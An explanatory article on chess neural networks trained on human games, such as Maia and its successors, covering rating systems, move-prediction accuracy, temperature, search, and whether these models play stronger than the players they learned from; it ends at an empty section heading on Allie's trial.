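# Chess models trained on human games, and whether they hold more skill than the players they learned from

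## Chess ratings, move prediction and the question of hidden skill

A human-trained chess model is a neural network that learns chess by predicting the moves people made in recorded games. It estimates how likely a person is to play each move, good or bad, whereas ordinary chess programs look for the move most likely to win. The best-known example is Maia, a family of nine networks that researchers at the University of Toronto, Cornell University and Microsoft Research released in 2020. Each network learned from players in one narrow band of skill.

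Chess models trained on human games can play full games themselves, so they can be rated on the same scale as the people they imitate. These ratings raise the question of whether a model trained only to predict the moves of mediocre players can play better than they do, or have skill that its ordinary play does not show.

### Ratings

A chess rating is a number that estimates a player's strength from results against other players. In the Elo system, which the Hungarian-American physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised, the gap between two ratings predicts the score between the players. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, that player's expected score per game is

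E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5, a 100-point advantage gives 0.64 and a 200-point advantage 0.76. For a 450-point advantage, 10^(−450/400) is about 0.075, so E is 1/1.075, or about 93%. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect some 93 points, which could mean 93 wins and 7 losses or 86 wins and 14 draws. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more when the result was a surprise, so a rating that is too low climbs until predicted and actual scores agree.

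Only the differences between chess ratings carry meaning. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, describes its scale as arbitrary, and its tables convert scores into rating gaps and back. The conversion is approximate. At a gap of exactly 400 points, the formula predicts that the favourite will score 90.9%, but ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that favourites scored 88.2% in 836 games with that gap. A rating that researchers infer from a few lopsided matches is therefore less certain than one based on many games against opponents of similar strength.

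Most research on human-trained models uses ratings from Lichess, a free and open-source chess site. According to Lichess' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the site uses statistician Mark Glickman's Glicko-2 system, which attaches an uncertainty to every rating. A new account starts at 1500 ± 1000, meaning there is a 95% probability that the player's true rating is between 500 and 2500. The interval narrows as the player completes games and widens during inactivity.

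### The Lichess games and their time controls

Lichess publishes all its rated games for anyone to download. By the end of June 2026 the archive held 7,949,495,674 games of standard chess, including more than 86 million from that month. Each record includes the moves, the result, the time control and both players' ratings, and records since April 2017 also include the clock time after every move. About 6% of the games have computer evaluations. A tag marks accounts that play through the site's interface for bots, so researchers can filter them out.

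Lichess keeps a separate rating for each speed of play. It estimates a game's length as the starting time plus 40 times the increment, the seconds a player gains with each move. Bullet covers estimates below three minutes, blitz runs up to eight, rapid up to 25, and anything longer is classical. A game with five minutes and a three-second increment is blitz, since its estimated length is 300 + 120 = 420 seconds. Chess.com draws the line between blitz and rapid at ten minutes and explains in *Why are there different ratings in live chess* that short and long games require largely different skills.

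A figure such as "1500" thus means little without the site and the time control. A claim that a model plays better than the players it learned from holds only if the model's rating and the players' ratings come from the same pool. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020), the paper that introduced Maia, puts the average Lichess rating at 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. A player rated 1100 is therefore much weaker than the average user of the site. The paper left out bullet games and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, since players short of time often care more about the clock than about move quality.

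### Engines as judges of moves

A chess engine searches through possible continuations and scores the positions they lead to. Stockfish, the engine used in most of these studies, is free, open-source and far stronger than any human. Engines had definitively overtaken the best players by 2005. Stockfish scores positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and the drop in score after a move measures how bad the move was.

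Centipawns are a poor measure of what a mistake costs, because the cost depends on the position. Lichess converts them into winning chances with a curve that it fitted to real games, which simplifies to

Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

Losing 300 centipawns in a level position lowers a player's winning chances from 50% to about 25%. For a player who is 900 centipawns ahead, the same loss lowers them only from about 96% to 90%. For this reason studies define a blunder by winning chances. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg count any move that lowers the mover's chances by 10 percentage points or more. On the Lichess curve, that is a loss of about 110 centipawns from a level position, or slightly more than a pawn.

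Players well above beginner level also blunder. In the sample game that Lichess publishes with its archive, a player rated 2100 with 18 seconds left made a knight move that lowered the evaluation from −0.12 to −3.15 pawns, or from about 49% to 24% on the same curve.

The conversion from engine evaluation to win probability depends on whose games supply the curve. Lichess uses games among players rated around 2300, whereas McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built a lookup table from their own data, recording the share of players who went on to win from each evaluation. A move that counts as a blunder under one conversion can therefore fall just short of the threshold under the other. Engine evaluations also don't measure how hard a good move was to find. They can show that a move was sound, which is enough to check a model's choices one at a time without waiting for game results.

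### How a network predicts a move

Human-trained models take one of two kinds of input. Some receive the position as a grid of squares with the pieces marked on them; Maia also receives the six most recent moves by each side. Others receive only the written record of the game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predict its next character. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the second kind on an alphabet of 32 symbols. These networks never receive the board or the rules, so they have to work out from the text where the pieces stand.

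In both kinds of model, the last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible output. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that all the values are positive and add up to 1. A position-based model gives a probability for each move directly, and the program ignores illegal moves. For a transcript model, the probability of a move is the product of the probabilities of its characters.

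Training adjusts the network to reduce its cross-entropy loss. For each position in the data, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the move the human played. Suppose a hundred players rated 1100 meet the same position. Sixty defend a threatened knight, thirty grab a pawn and lose the knight, and ten play something else. A network that predicts 60%, 30% and 10% has an average loss of 0.90. A network that gives 98% to the correct defence and 1% to each alternative plays much better chess, but its average loss is 1.85. The loss is lowest when the network matches the true proportions, including the 30% who blunder. Zhang and colleagues state that, in general, with unlimited data and a network able to fit any function, the model that minimises the loss reproduces the average of the individual players' move distributions.

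The hundred players in this example are a simplification, since most positions outside the opening occur only once in the whole archive. The network has to estimate the proportions from similar positions. This works for blunders only if people make them in regular ways, and to a considerable extent they do. According to the University of Toronto group's introduction to Maia, even when a player made a mistake as bad as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicted that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time.

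### Temperature

A prediction is a set of probabilities, and to play a game the program has to pick one move. Temperature, written T, controls how. The program divides each logit z by T before it applies softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Sampling at temperature T raises each predicted probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 the model plays each move as often as it predicts people would. In the example above, T = 0.5 turns 60%, 30% and 10% into about 78%, 20% and 2%, and T = 0.1 gives the correct defence more than 99.8%. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even, so at T = 1.5 the blunder rises from 30% to 33%. As T approaches 0, the model's play approaches greedy play, in which it always chooses its most likely move.

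In their theory, Zhang and colleagues write the formula with probabilities in place of the logits used here. The two versions agree at the greedy limit but differ elsewhere. With probabilities in the exponent, T = 1 would flatten the model's predictions instead of leaving them unchanged. Their experiments treat T = 1 as the original distribution, which fits the version with logits. In transcript models, temperature acts on characters rather than whole moves, so greedy play can miss the most likely move. For example, if two knight moves have probabilities of 25% and 20% and a pawn move has 35%, the most likely first character is N, and greedy play picks a knight move although the pawn move is more likely than either.

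Lowering the temperature does not change the network, so any strength that appears at T = 0.1 but not at T = 1 was already in its predictions, mixed with the mistakes.

### Two kinds of extra skill

A network trained only on the games of players rated about 1100 may hold more skill than they do, for two reasons. The first is error averaging. If the players make different mistakes but most of them find the same good move, that move will often be the most likely one, so a model that always plays its most likely move avoids errors that each of the players sometimes makes. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues appealed to this effect in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* when they compared their weakest model to a committee of 1100-rated players. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that many of the players share, because training makes the network more likely to repeat them.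 The second reason is that predicting exactly when a person will overlook something may require the network to detect what the person overlooks.

A model has skill beyond its training players if it plays better than the strongest of them. Zhang and colleagues make this precise by scoring every move with a reward and requiring the model's average reward to exceed that of the best individual in the data. Evidence for such skill would be a model that is trained under a rating cap, a limit on the ratings of the players whose games it learns from, and then earns a rating clearly above the cap in the same pool. Some doubt would remain because ratings are estimates. A strong player who opens a new Lichess account starts at 1500, so a cap at or above 1500 could let in games by someone much stronger than their rating.

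The other claim is that conditioning makes a model play worse than it could. Many models are given the rating of the player whose moves they are to predict, and the same network plays better moves when that rating is set to 2000 than when it is set to 1100. The input can also imply a weak player without stating a rating, as when a transcript opens with several blunders and the most likely continuation is another. To show that conditioning is limiting a model's play, an experimenter keeps the network's weights fixed, changes the input or the network's internal state, and finds stronger moves in the same positions. The temperature also has to stay fixed, because greedier play could produce stronger moves by itself.

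A chess model may have more skill than it shows, and it may play better than the people it learned from, but neither implies the other. A network trained on players rated 800 to 2500 that plays at 1100 when the input calls for it has much more skill than it is using, yet it may never play better than the best players in its data. A network trained only on players rated 1300 or below that plays at 1500 is stronger than all of them, even if no change of input makes it play better. Both could also be true of the same rating-capped model, which would then improve further once the experimenter changed what its input implied about the player.

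Chess is unusually well suited to testing whether a model holds more skill than the players it learned from. Players have ratings based on game results rather than on anyone's opinion of their play, and an engine stronger than any human can check any single move. Billions of games are available, by players ranging from near-beginners to world champions, so researchers can choose whose play a network learns from and still have enough data to train it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess for much the same reasons. Most other fields where models learn from people lack at least one of these advantages. Written answers to medical or legal questions, for example, seldom come with a reliable score for the writer, and no engine can mark them.

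## Measurement: how well models predict the moves of players at a given rating

The usual test of a human-trained chess model is its move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the move it ranks first is the move the person played. No model can score 100%, because players with the same rating disagree, and the same player may choose different moves in the same position. Accuracy therefore depends on the players as well as the model, and comparisons between models mean little unless they were tested on the same positions.

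### The 2020 Maia study

Before Maia, chess sites usually gave weaker players a manageable opponent by limiting how many moves ahead a strong engine could search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg knew of no measurements of whether such engines make the moves that weak players make, so they tested this first. They used Lichess games from December 2019, a month they kept out of the training data. They sorted the games into bands 100 rating points wide and drew 10,000 games between players in the same band from each of the nine bands from 1100 to 1900. They dropped moves from time scrambles and the first ten plies of each game (a ply is one move by one player), since many people play their openings from memory. This left about 500,000 positions per band.

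Stockfish, at search depths from 1 to 15, matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and depth 15 did about five percentage points better on players in the 1900 band than on those in the 1100 band. None of the fifteen versions matched 1200-rated players best, as an engine that resembled a 1200-rated person would. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns by playing against itself, reached 46% in its strongest version, but its accuracy hardly varied with the players' rating. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

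McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia by adapting Leela's network design and training it on human games instead of self-play games. Each of Maia's nine networks learned from 12 million games in a single rating band, as many as Leela needs to go from random moves to superhuman strength. Maia predicts a move by running the position through the network once, without search, and choosing the legal move with the highest score.

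| Model | Band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |

Each Maia's accuracy peaked at one rating and declined for players rated above or below it. The lowest accuracy, 46%, came when Maia 1900 predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, and it equaled the best engine's accuracy at any level.

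Most of the models are best at predicting players one rating band above those they were trained on, and Maia 1500 is best at predicting players two bands above. The study does not explain why. Good moves are easier to predict than bad ones, so any model has an advantage when it predicts somewhat stronger players. Error averaging would also shift peak accuracy toward stronger players, because a model's top-ranked move leaves out mistakes that only a minority make. The accuracy curves cannot separate these two effects.

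The networks also agreed with one another surprisingly often. Maia 1100 and Maia 1300 ranked the same move first in 79% of positions. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 did so in 65%, even though the Elo formula gives a 1900-rated player an expected 99% of the points against an 1100-rated player.

### One network for every rating

The nine Maia networks were trained separately, so their predictions may not change consistently as ratings rise. The 1300 network might predict the right move, the 1400 network a blunder, and the 1500 network the right move again. In one puzzle with a checkmate in one move, Maia 1100 found the mate and Maia 1700 missed it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes ratings as an input.

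Maia-2 receives the current position and the rating categories of the player to move and the opponent. There are 11 categories: below 1100, nine bands of 100 points, and 2000 or above. The network learns an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, for each category. The researchers used separate embeddings instead of a simpler single number for the rating because they expected behaviour to change unevenly as players improve.

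The position first passes through a stack of convolutional layers, which turn it into a set of feature maps, board-shaped grids that each record some learned pattern. Ratings play no part in these layers. Attention layers then combine the maps. In attention, each map produces a query, a key and a value, and the match between one map's query and another map's key decides how much of the second map's value goes into the result. Maia-2 adds the rating embeddings to the queries:

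Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o)W

Here e_a and e_o are the embeddings of the active player and the opponent, ⊕ concatenates them, and W is a learned matrix that converts the result to the size of a query. Each attention head then computes softmax(Q*Kᵀ/√d)V as usual, where d is the size of a key. Changing the ratings therefore changes how much weight each part of the convolutional layers' description of the board receives, but the description itself is the same for a beginner as for a master.

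Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million rapid games (9.1 billion positions) played from January 2013 to November 2023. They over-sampled games between players of unequal strength, which the 2020 study had left out. Maia-2 has 23 million parameters, compared with 92 million for the nine Maia models combined.

Averaged across three groups of players (below 1600, 1600 to 2000, and above 2000), Maia-2 matched 53.3% of moves, and the best single Maia matched 51.4%. This comparison slightly favors Maia-2, because a single Maia has to predict levels it never trained on. Using the best Maia for each group would raise the older models' average to 52.4%. Maia-2's gain over those models was largest for players between 1600 and 2000, at 1.5 points, and was only 0.2 points for players below 1600.

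Accuracy ignores how much probability a model gives to the human move when the model ranks another move first. Perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, takes this into account. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as one that gives four moves equal probability. Maia-2 lowered perplexity from 4.67, the best value for a 2020 Maia, to 4.07, which raised the typical probability of the move played from about 21% to 25%. Accuracy and perplexity can rank models differently. For players below 1600, Maia 1100 had a higher accuracy than Maia 1900 but a worse perplexity, though Tang and colleagues measured the two on different sets of positions.

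The Maia-2 paper also tests whether a model's predictions change sensibly as the rating it is given rises. A position is monotonic for a model if the probability of the correct move increases at every step up the ratings. It is transitional if the model's top choice is a suboptimal move at every rating up to some point and the best move at every rating above it. In a sample of 100,000 positions, Maia-2 treated 27% as monotonic, against about 1% for the nine original Maia models. The difference in transitional positions was smaller, 22% against 17%, and almost disappeared for players above 2000. In a mate-in-one puzzle, Maia-2 gave the mating move a probability of 22% at 1100 and 45% at 1900, and ranked it first from 1500 upwards.

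In a transitional position, the model can find the better move but doesn't predict it when conditioned on a lower rating. About a fifth of positions are transitional. They aren't evidence that the model is more skilled than the players it learned from, because those players included people rated above 2000, who could have played the better move.

Changing the rating given for the player to move altered the top-ranked move in up to 22% of positions, whereas changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%. Raising the rating also improved the predicted moves. When Tang and colleagues checked them with Stockfish, the average centipawn loss and the blunder rate both fell smoothly.

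### Maia-3 and the limit on prediction

The best published results for players across the whole rating range come from Maia-3 (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, *Chessformer*, 2026). It uses a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit of input and receives the current position and the seven before it. The network adds a learned adjustment to its attention scores that reflects how pieces move, so two squares on the same open diagonal can count as close together.

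Maia-3 represents a player's rating as a blend of two learned embeddings, a weak one for a rating of 0 and a strong one for 5000. For a rating k, the weak embedding's share is (5000 − k)/5000, so a 1500-rated player is represented as 70% weak and 30% strong. The model can therefore take any rating, including values far above those of human players, although training does little to determine how it behaves at those ratings.

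Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that all skill levels carried equal weight. They tested it on 884,049 blitz positions from 2022, which another group had compiled for Allie, a model that reads a game as a sequence of moves.

| Model | Parameters | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
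| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| 2020 Maia nearest the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |

Part of the five-point lead over Maia-2 probably comes from the choice of games, because Maia-2 learned from rapid chess and this test uses blitz, where ratings mean something different. Game history also improves accuracy. A small Maia-3 predicted 54.0% of moves correctly from the current position alone and 55.4% with seven earlier positions, but extending the history to 31 positions gave no further improvement. The gain was largest at low ratings. Monroe and colleagues think the earlier moves help by revealing something about the player, in which case the history would act as an implicit rating input.

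Accuracy seems to have stopped improving below the top levels. It levels off near 50% for players of low and intermediate rating, and larger networks add little, whereas for very strong players Maia-3 improved on earlier searchless models by up to 5%. The researchers argue that weak players are inconsistent, so no model can remove much of the uncertainty about their moves. They also say that strong players are more consistent but have reasons for their moves that are harder to learn, so a better network still helps. Accuracy may not keep rising with rating, since it appeared to drop above about 2600.

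If this account is right, a large share of weak players' mistakes follows no pattern that a network can learn from a rating and a few previous moves. Error averaging removes these mistakes, and can do so even when most players go wrong, provided their errors are spread over several moves.

### How predictable mistakes are

All of these models predict good moves better than bad ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg graded each human move by how much it lowered the player's winning chances according to Stockfish, and found that accuracy generally fell as the moves got worse. Maia predicted moves better than Leela at almost every grade, including blunders. Maia-2 improved on Maia across most of the range, and its advantage in the probability given to the move played was larger for blunders and smaller errors than for the best moves.

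*Introducing Maia* (Maia Chess, 2020) shows with an example how a mistake can be typical of players at certain ratings. White, with a large advantage, can push a pawn to attack the enemy queen or use the same pawn to capture on the edge of the board. The push is tempting, but it lets the queen escape by taking a pawn, and White loses most of the advantage. The Maia models for ratings 1100 to 1400 predicted the push, which White played in the game, and those for 1500 to 1900 predicted the capture.

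The team took the separate peaks in the accuracy curves as evidence that human play is not just a mixture of good moves and random blunders. If it were, and weaker players only blundered more often, the best prediction at every level would be the good move, and nobody could build a model of 1100-rated style. But Maia 1100 predicts 1100-rated players better than Maia 1900 does, so it must have learned choices that are typical of weaker players and that stronger players have given up. Move matching cannot establish more than this about a model's knowledge of error. Some blunders may still be random, and the plateau in Maia-3's results suggests that many are.

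A related task is to predict whether a player is about to blunder, without predicting the move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained separate networks on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves, and tested them on nine million of each, so guessing would score 50%. Their best network reached 67.7% from the position alone, and 71.7% when it also received the players' ratings, the time left on the clock and the engine's evaluation. The position alone therefore accounted for most of the improvement over guessing. A random forest, which is a simpler method, reached 56.4% from the position alone and 63.0% with the added information.

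These specialised networks predicted blunders far better than an attempt to estimate blunder risk from the move-prediction models. A network can rank moves well for a rating band and still be poor at predicting when a player will blunder.

Blunders are easier to predict in positions that many people have faced. For positions that occurred more than ten times in their data, the researchers had networks predict whether more than 10% of the players had blundered. The best network was right 76.9% of the time. They suggest that grouping decisions reduces noise, which fits the idea that some positions are traps for many players, while single blunders depend more on chance. The repeated positions come almost entirely from openings and endings. Even when a trap catches more than a tenth of players, most may avoid it, and a model that always plays the most common move would then avoid it too.

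### Models of individual players

Models given only a rating and a few previous moves plateau near 50% accuracy, but further training on one player's games can improve predictions for that player. In 2022 McIlroy-Young and co-workers trained Maia networks further in this way. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, puts the gain at 4 to 5 percentage points, and Maia Chess reports accuracies of up to 65% for particular players. The method needed at least 5,000 games per player, and with about 1,000 the tuned network was often worse than the one it started from. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have 5,000 games on record, which would take a typical person about 1,000 hours to play.

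Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, cut the number of games needed to model an individual player to about 20. They started from Maia-2 and chose players with long game histories at every level as "prototypes". They replaced the rating-band embedding with a personal embedding for each prototype, then trained the whole network further so that it responded to differences between individuals. For a new player, a second network compares the player's moves with those of the prototypes and sets the initial embedding to a weighted average of the closest prototypes' embeddings. Training then adjusts only that embedding.

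For 110 players absent from its training data, the model predicted 53.2% of moves correctly with 20 games per player and 53.7% with 500, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. Tuning Maia-2's embedding directly, without the prototypes, gained only about half a percentage point. A simpler version that started from the player's rating and used about 2,500 games per player beat Maia-2 by about two points for players below 2000 and one point for stronger players. The network that matches players to prototypes also identified the right player among 1,100 candidates 89% of the time from about 20 games.

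These gains show that players with the same rating differ in consistent ways. Some of the differences must be mistakes that one player repeats and others at the same level do not make. Preferences between equally good moves would also raise accuracy, however, and the published figures do not separate the two. A network given only the rating cannot distinguish the players who make a particular mistake from those who do not, so it favors the move that most of them choose. A network tuned to one player learns that player's mistakes, so it should lose some of the strength that error averaging provides.

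Among elite players, individual style makes only a small difference, at least in the moves themselves. Carlson took players rated above 2500 and added a 32-number style embedding for each to a model that already accounted for rating. The embeddings lowered the average loss by about 0.3% for players rated 2500 to 2800 and by 0.5% to 1.5% for those rated above 2800.

Elite players differ clearly in their openings. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, modelled eight leading grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, from their games against players outside the group, and then had the models play one another. One of the two methods matched the opening choices in the grandmasters' real games against each other well enough to identify the players. Of the 40,320 ways to pair the eight modelled players with the eight names, the correct one gave the closest match. An opening repertoire is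 more a matter of taste than of error, so a gain from tuning a model to one player does not always reflect that player's mistakes.

Accuracy may be the wrong measure for a model of one person. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that it penalises the natural variation in a player's choices. In that paper, models of 16 world champions matched fewer individual moves once they used search, but the models' overall distribution of moves came closer to the champions' own.

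### Accuracy and playing strength

Move-matching accuracy counts only a model's first choice, so the most accurate model is one that always plays the most common move. In the earlier example of a hundred players, sixty of whom defend a threatened knight while thirty lose it, a model that always defends the knight matches 60% of them. If the other ten all chose the same third move, a model that sampled its moves in the players' own proportions would match only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%, even though its distribution of moves would be identical to theirs. The more accurate model is also the better player here, since it never loses the knight. But in a position where sixty of the hundred lose the knight, the most accurate model loses it every time. The same accuracy is therefore compatible with play well above or well below the level of the people in the data.

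An engine's strength is only loosely related to how often it matches human moves. Stockfish versions with search depths of 11, 13 and 15 differ considerably in strength but matched human moves almost equally often. The depth 1 version, by far the weakest, matched 39.1% of the moves of players in the 1900 band, while the depth 5 version matched 35.4%.

Search can also reduce how accurately human-trained models predict human moves, even though it is what makes engines of this type strong. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave two of the Maia models ten rollouts of tree search, in which the program follows promising continuations and uses the network to judge where they lead. The models' accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more rollouts made no difference. The effect depends on the search method. Allie, which searches for longer in positions where people usually think longer, gained 0.2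 points.

Calculation does help predict the moves of the strongest players. Carlson took the 16 moves that Maia-3 considered most likely, had Stockfish evaluate them, and trained a small network to re-rank them. The average prediction loss fell by less than 1% for players rated between 2500 and 2800, 4.3% between 2800 and 2900, about 12% between 2900 and 3000, and 22% above 3000, though the last group had only 105 players. The largest reduction, 41%, came in positions where Maia-3's first choice failed tactically and the player found a better move. Maia-3, which doesn't search, therefore misses part of what the strongest players do.

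Hanna met a similar limit when trying to make a network of the same type play as a grandmaster. The network had trained on games from a broad range of levels, so Hanna used Stockfish to reduce the probability of poor moves among the five most likely. A move one pawn worse than the best kept about 14% of its original weight relative to the best move.

Carlson also found that between 76% and 98% of the raw samples of moves by players rated above 3000 came from accounts that belonged to engines or that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. A model meant to imitate humans learns to copy engines if it is trained on these games without filtering, and any claim that it outplays the people in its data becomes hard to check.

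The 2020 study hints that a model trained on weaker players may choose better moves than they do. Stockfish at depth 15 chose the same move as Maia 1100 in 42% of the test positions. It matched human players about 36% of the time in the 1100 band and 41% in the 1900 band. Maia 1100, which was trained on 1100-rated players, therefore agrees with a strong engine roughly as often as 1900-rated players do. Averaging out individual players' errors would produce such a result, but the comparison is uneven because the Maia figure covers positions from all nine bands and each human figure covers only one. Engine agreement also counts a harmless second-best move and a move that loses the queen as equal misses. Measuring Maia 1100's strength requires games against rated opponents, like those the Maia bots play on Lichess.

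## Observation: the strength of human-trained bots against people online

Three of the nine Maia networks from 2020 play on Lichess through bot accounts. Maia 1100 plays as maia1, Maia 1500 as maia5 and Maia 1900 as maia9. Anyone can challenge them to rated games, so they earn ratings as people do. These ratings are based on a great many games. By June 2024, maia1 had accumulated 8,332 days of playing time in little more than four years by playing many games at once.

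### Ratings of the Maia bots

The table shows the ratings on copies of the bots' Lichess profile pages from May and June 2024, with a range where copies from different days differ. The pages are *Maia Chess 1100* for maia1, *Maia Chess 1500* for maia5 and the corresponding page for maia9.

| Bot | Ratings of its training players | Bullet | Blitz | Rapid | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100–1199 | 1520 | 1411–1459 | 1510–1530 | 1576–1605 |
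| maia5 | 1500–1599 | 1657–1686 | 1498 | 1662 | no figure |
| maia9 | 1900–1999 | no figure | 1644 | no figure | no figure |

A player in the middle of maia1's training band is rated about 1150. The bot was rated 260 to 310 points higher in blitz and more than 420 points higher in classical chess. Taken at face value, a 309-point lead means it would score 86% against such a player. The bot maia5 was 110 to 140 points above the middle of its band in bullet and rapid, but about 50 below it in blitz. In blitz, maia9 was about 300 points below the players it learned from. A copy of its Lichess page from April 2026 lists a rating of 1686, which is still 264 points below them and corresponds to a score of about 18% against a typical player from its training data.

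When Anderson and colleagues announced the bots, they wrote that each Maia plays above the range it learned from. These ratings support the claim for maia1 and contradict it for maia9. The bots also differ much less in strength than the players they imitate. Maia 1900 learned from players rated 800 points above those used for Maia 1100, yet in June 2024 maia9's blitz rating was only 185 points above maia1's. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in the ratings of its time. Jacob, Wu and colleagues judged maia9 clearly weaker than the players it imitates at every speed except bullet.

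### The committee explanation

Anderson and colleagues attribute the bots' ratings to error averaging, in which Maia 1100 plays like a committee of 1100-rated players, though they add that it still makes plenty of human-like blunders. A copy of the project's software notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, gives the same explanation. According to the notes, users should turn search off by limiting the program to one node, so that it evaluates only the current position. If the Lichess bots run this way, maia1 does not look ahead, and its extra strength comes from the network and the rule for picking a move.

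The committee explanation fits maia1 but not maia9, because players rated 1900 also make individual mistakes that averaging should remove. Weak calculation is the most likely thing holding maia9 back. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply, which a network that evaluates each position once can't imitate well. They found maia9 keeping up only in bullet, which leaves little time for planning. After three games at 15 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, a Lichess user commented on Anderson and colleagues' announcement that maia9 made too many mistakes for slow chess and seemed tuned for blitz.

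On this view, a bot's strength is the level of its training players, plus what it gains from averaging, minus what it loses by not calculating. The gain is larger than the loss for maia1 but smaller for maia9.

A bot trained on human games may be weaker than the players it learned from, because a weak network makes mistakes that no committee of those players would make. The Lichess post *Please play our final class project bot* describes a bot that learned from games played at around 1500 and had a rating of 1200. The students who built it doubted that rating because the bot had mostly played other bots.

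### How far to trust the ratings

The Maia ratings and the ratings of the training players come from different pools. The training games were played before December 2019 at several speeds, whereas each bot has a separate rating for each speed, earned years later. The choice of speed alone changes maia1's margin by more than 100 points. The ratings also drift. On Lichess, maia1's blitz rating was 1411 on 27 May 2024 and 1459 ten days later.

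The bots' opponents also make their ratings less reliable. Many of the games on the bots' pages are casual and don't affect ratings, so the ratings reflect only opponents who chose to play rated games. On one Lichess page, maia1's rated opponents included an account with a provisional rating of 859, in a "classical" game that gave each player 45 seconds plus three minutes a move. People may also try less hard against a program or use it to test openings, which would inflate its rating. A program that always plays its most likely move repeats itself, so a person who finds a winning line can use it again, which would lower the program's rating. The size of either effect is unknown.

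Time pressure favors the bots because the network, unlike its opponents, plays the same move with two seconds on the clock as with two minutes. Of nine rated games on Lichess' *Maia Chess 1900* page in April 2026, three ended when a player ran out of time. One of those was a ten-minute game that had barely left the opening, so the player had probably abandoned it. But time pressure cannot account for all of maia1's margin, since its highest rating is in classical chess, where people have the most time.

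Finally, the rating reflects the network playing greedily. If it sampled its moves at temperature 1, it should lose most of the benefit of averaging. A proper control would have that sampling version play the same opponents under the same label. The Maia accounts provide no such control, but a trial of a later model, Allie, comes close.

### How search uses a human-trained network

Allie's trial also tested search, which lets a program find moves that its network would not choose alone. Programs of this type usually use Monte Carlo tree search, which needs a move predictor and a position evaluator, both outputs of the network. The evaluator estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A human-trained evaluator learns to do this from the results of people's games.

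The program builds a tree of possible continuations, usually adding one position per step, or rollout. On the way down the tree it follows, at each position, the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

p(a) is the predicted probability of move a, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions it led to. The constant c sets the predictor's weight. When the search reaches a new position, the evaluator scores it, and the program updates Q for every move on the path. After the last rollout, the program favors the moves it has tried most often.

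Suppose that 60% of players at some level grab a pawn and lose a knight, while 30% defend the knight, and let c be 1. The search tries the grab first because it is more probable, and the evaluator scores the result at −0.5. The formula then gives the grab −0.5 + 0.6/2 = −0.2. The untried defense, with its Q counted as zero, gets 0.3, so the search tries it next. If the evaluator scores the defense at 0.1, the formula still ranks it higher, and the search keeps trying it. Greedy play would have lost the knight because it picks the most common move. Search can therefore correct mistakes that the training players share, which error averaging can't do.

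The result is approximately the set of move probabilities π that maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from the predictor's probabilities. The penalty weight λ rises with c and falls as the number of rollouts grows. With a large c the program plays almost exactly as its predictor does, and with a small one it follows the evaluator.

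Jacob and colleagues used this to keep search close to human play. They added 50 rollouts to Maia 1100, 1500 and 1900 and varied c. The 2020 study had found that search made Maia's predictions worse, but with a suitable c it made them slightly better. The best c was lower for Maia 1900 than for the two weaker networks, so strong players' moves look more like the product of search. They also ran the same test in Go and played 1,000 games per setting between the network with search and the network alone, both sampling at temperature 1. Most settings improved both prediction and results, and some won more than 90% of the games. By the Elo formula, 90% is a lead of about 380 points. None of these games involved people, and a program's lead over its own network may not carry over to other opponents.

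### Allie's trial against people

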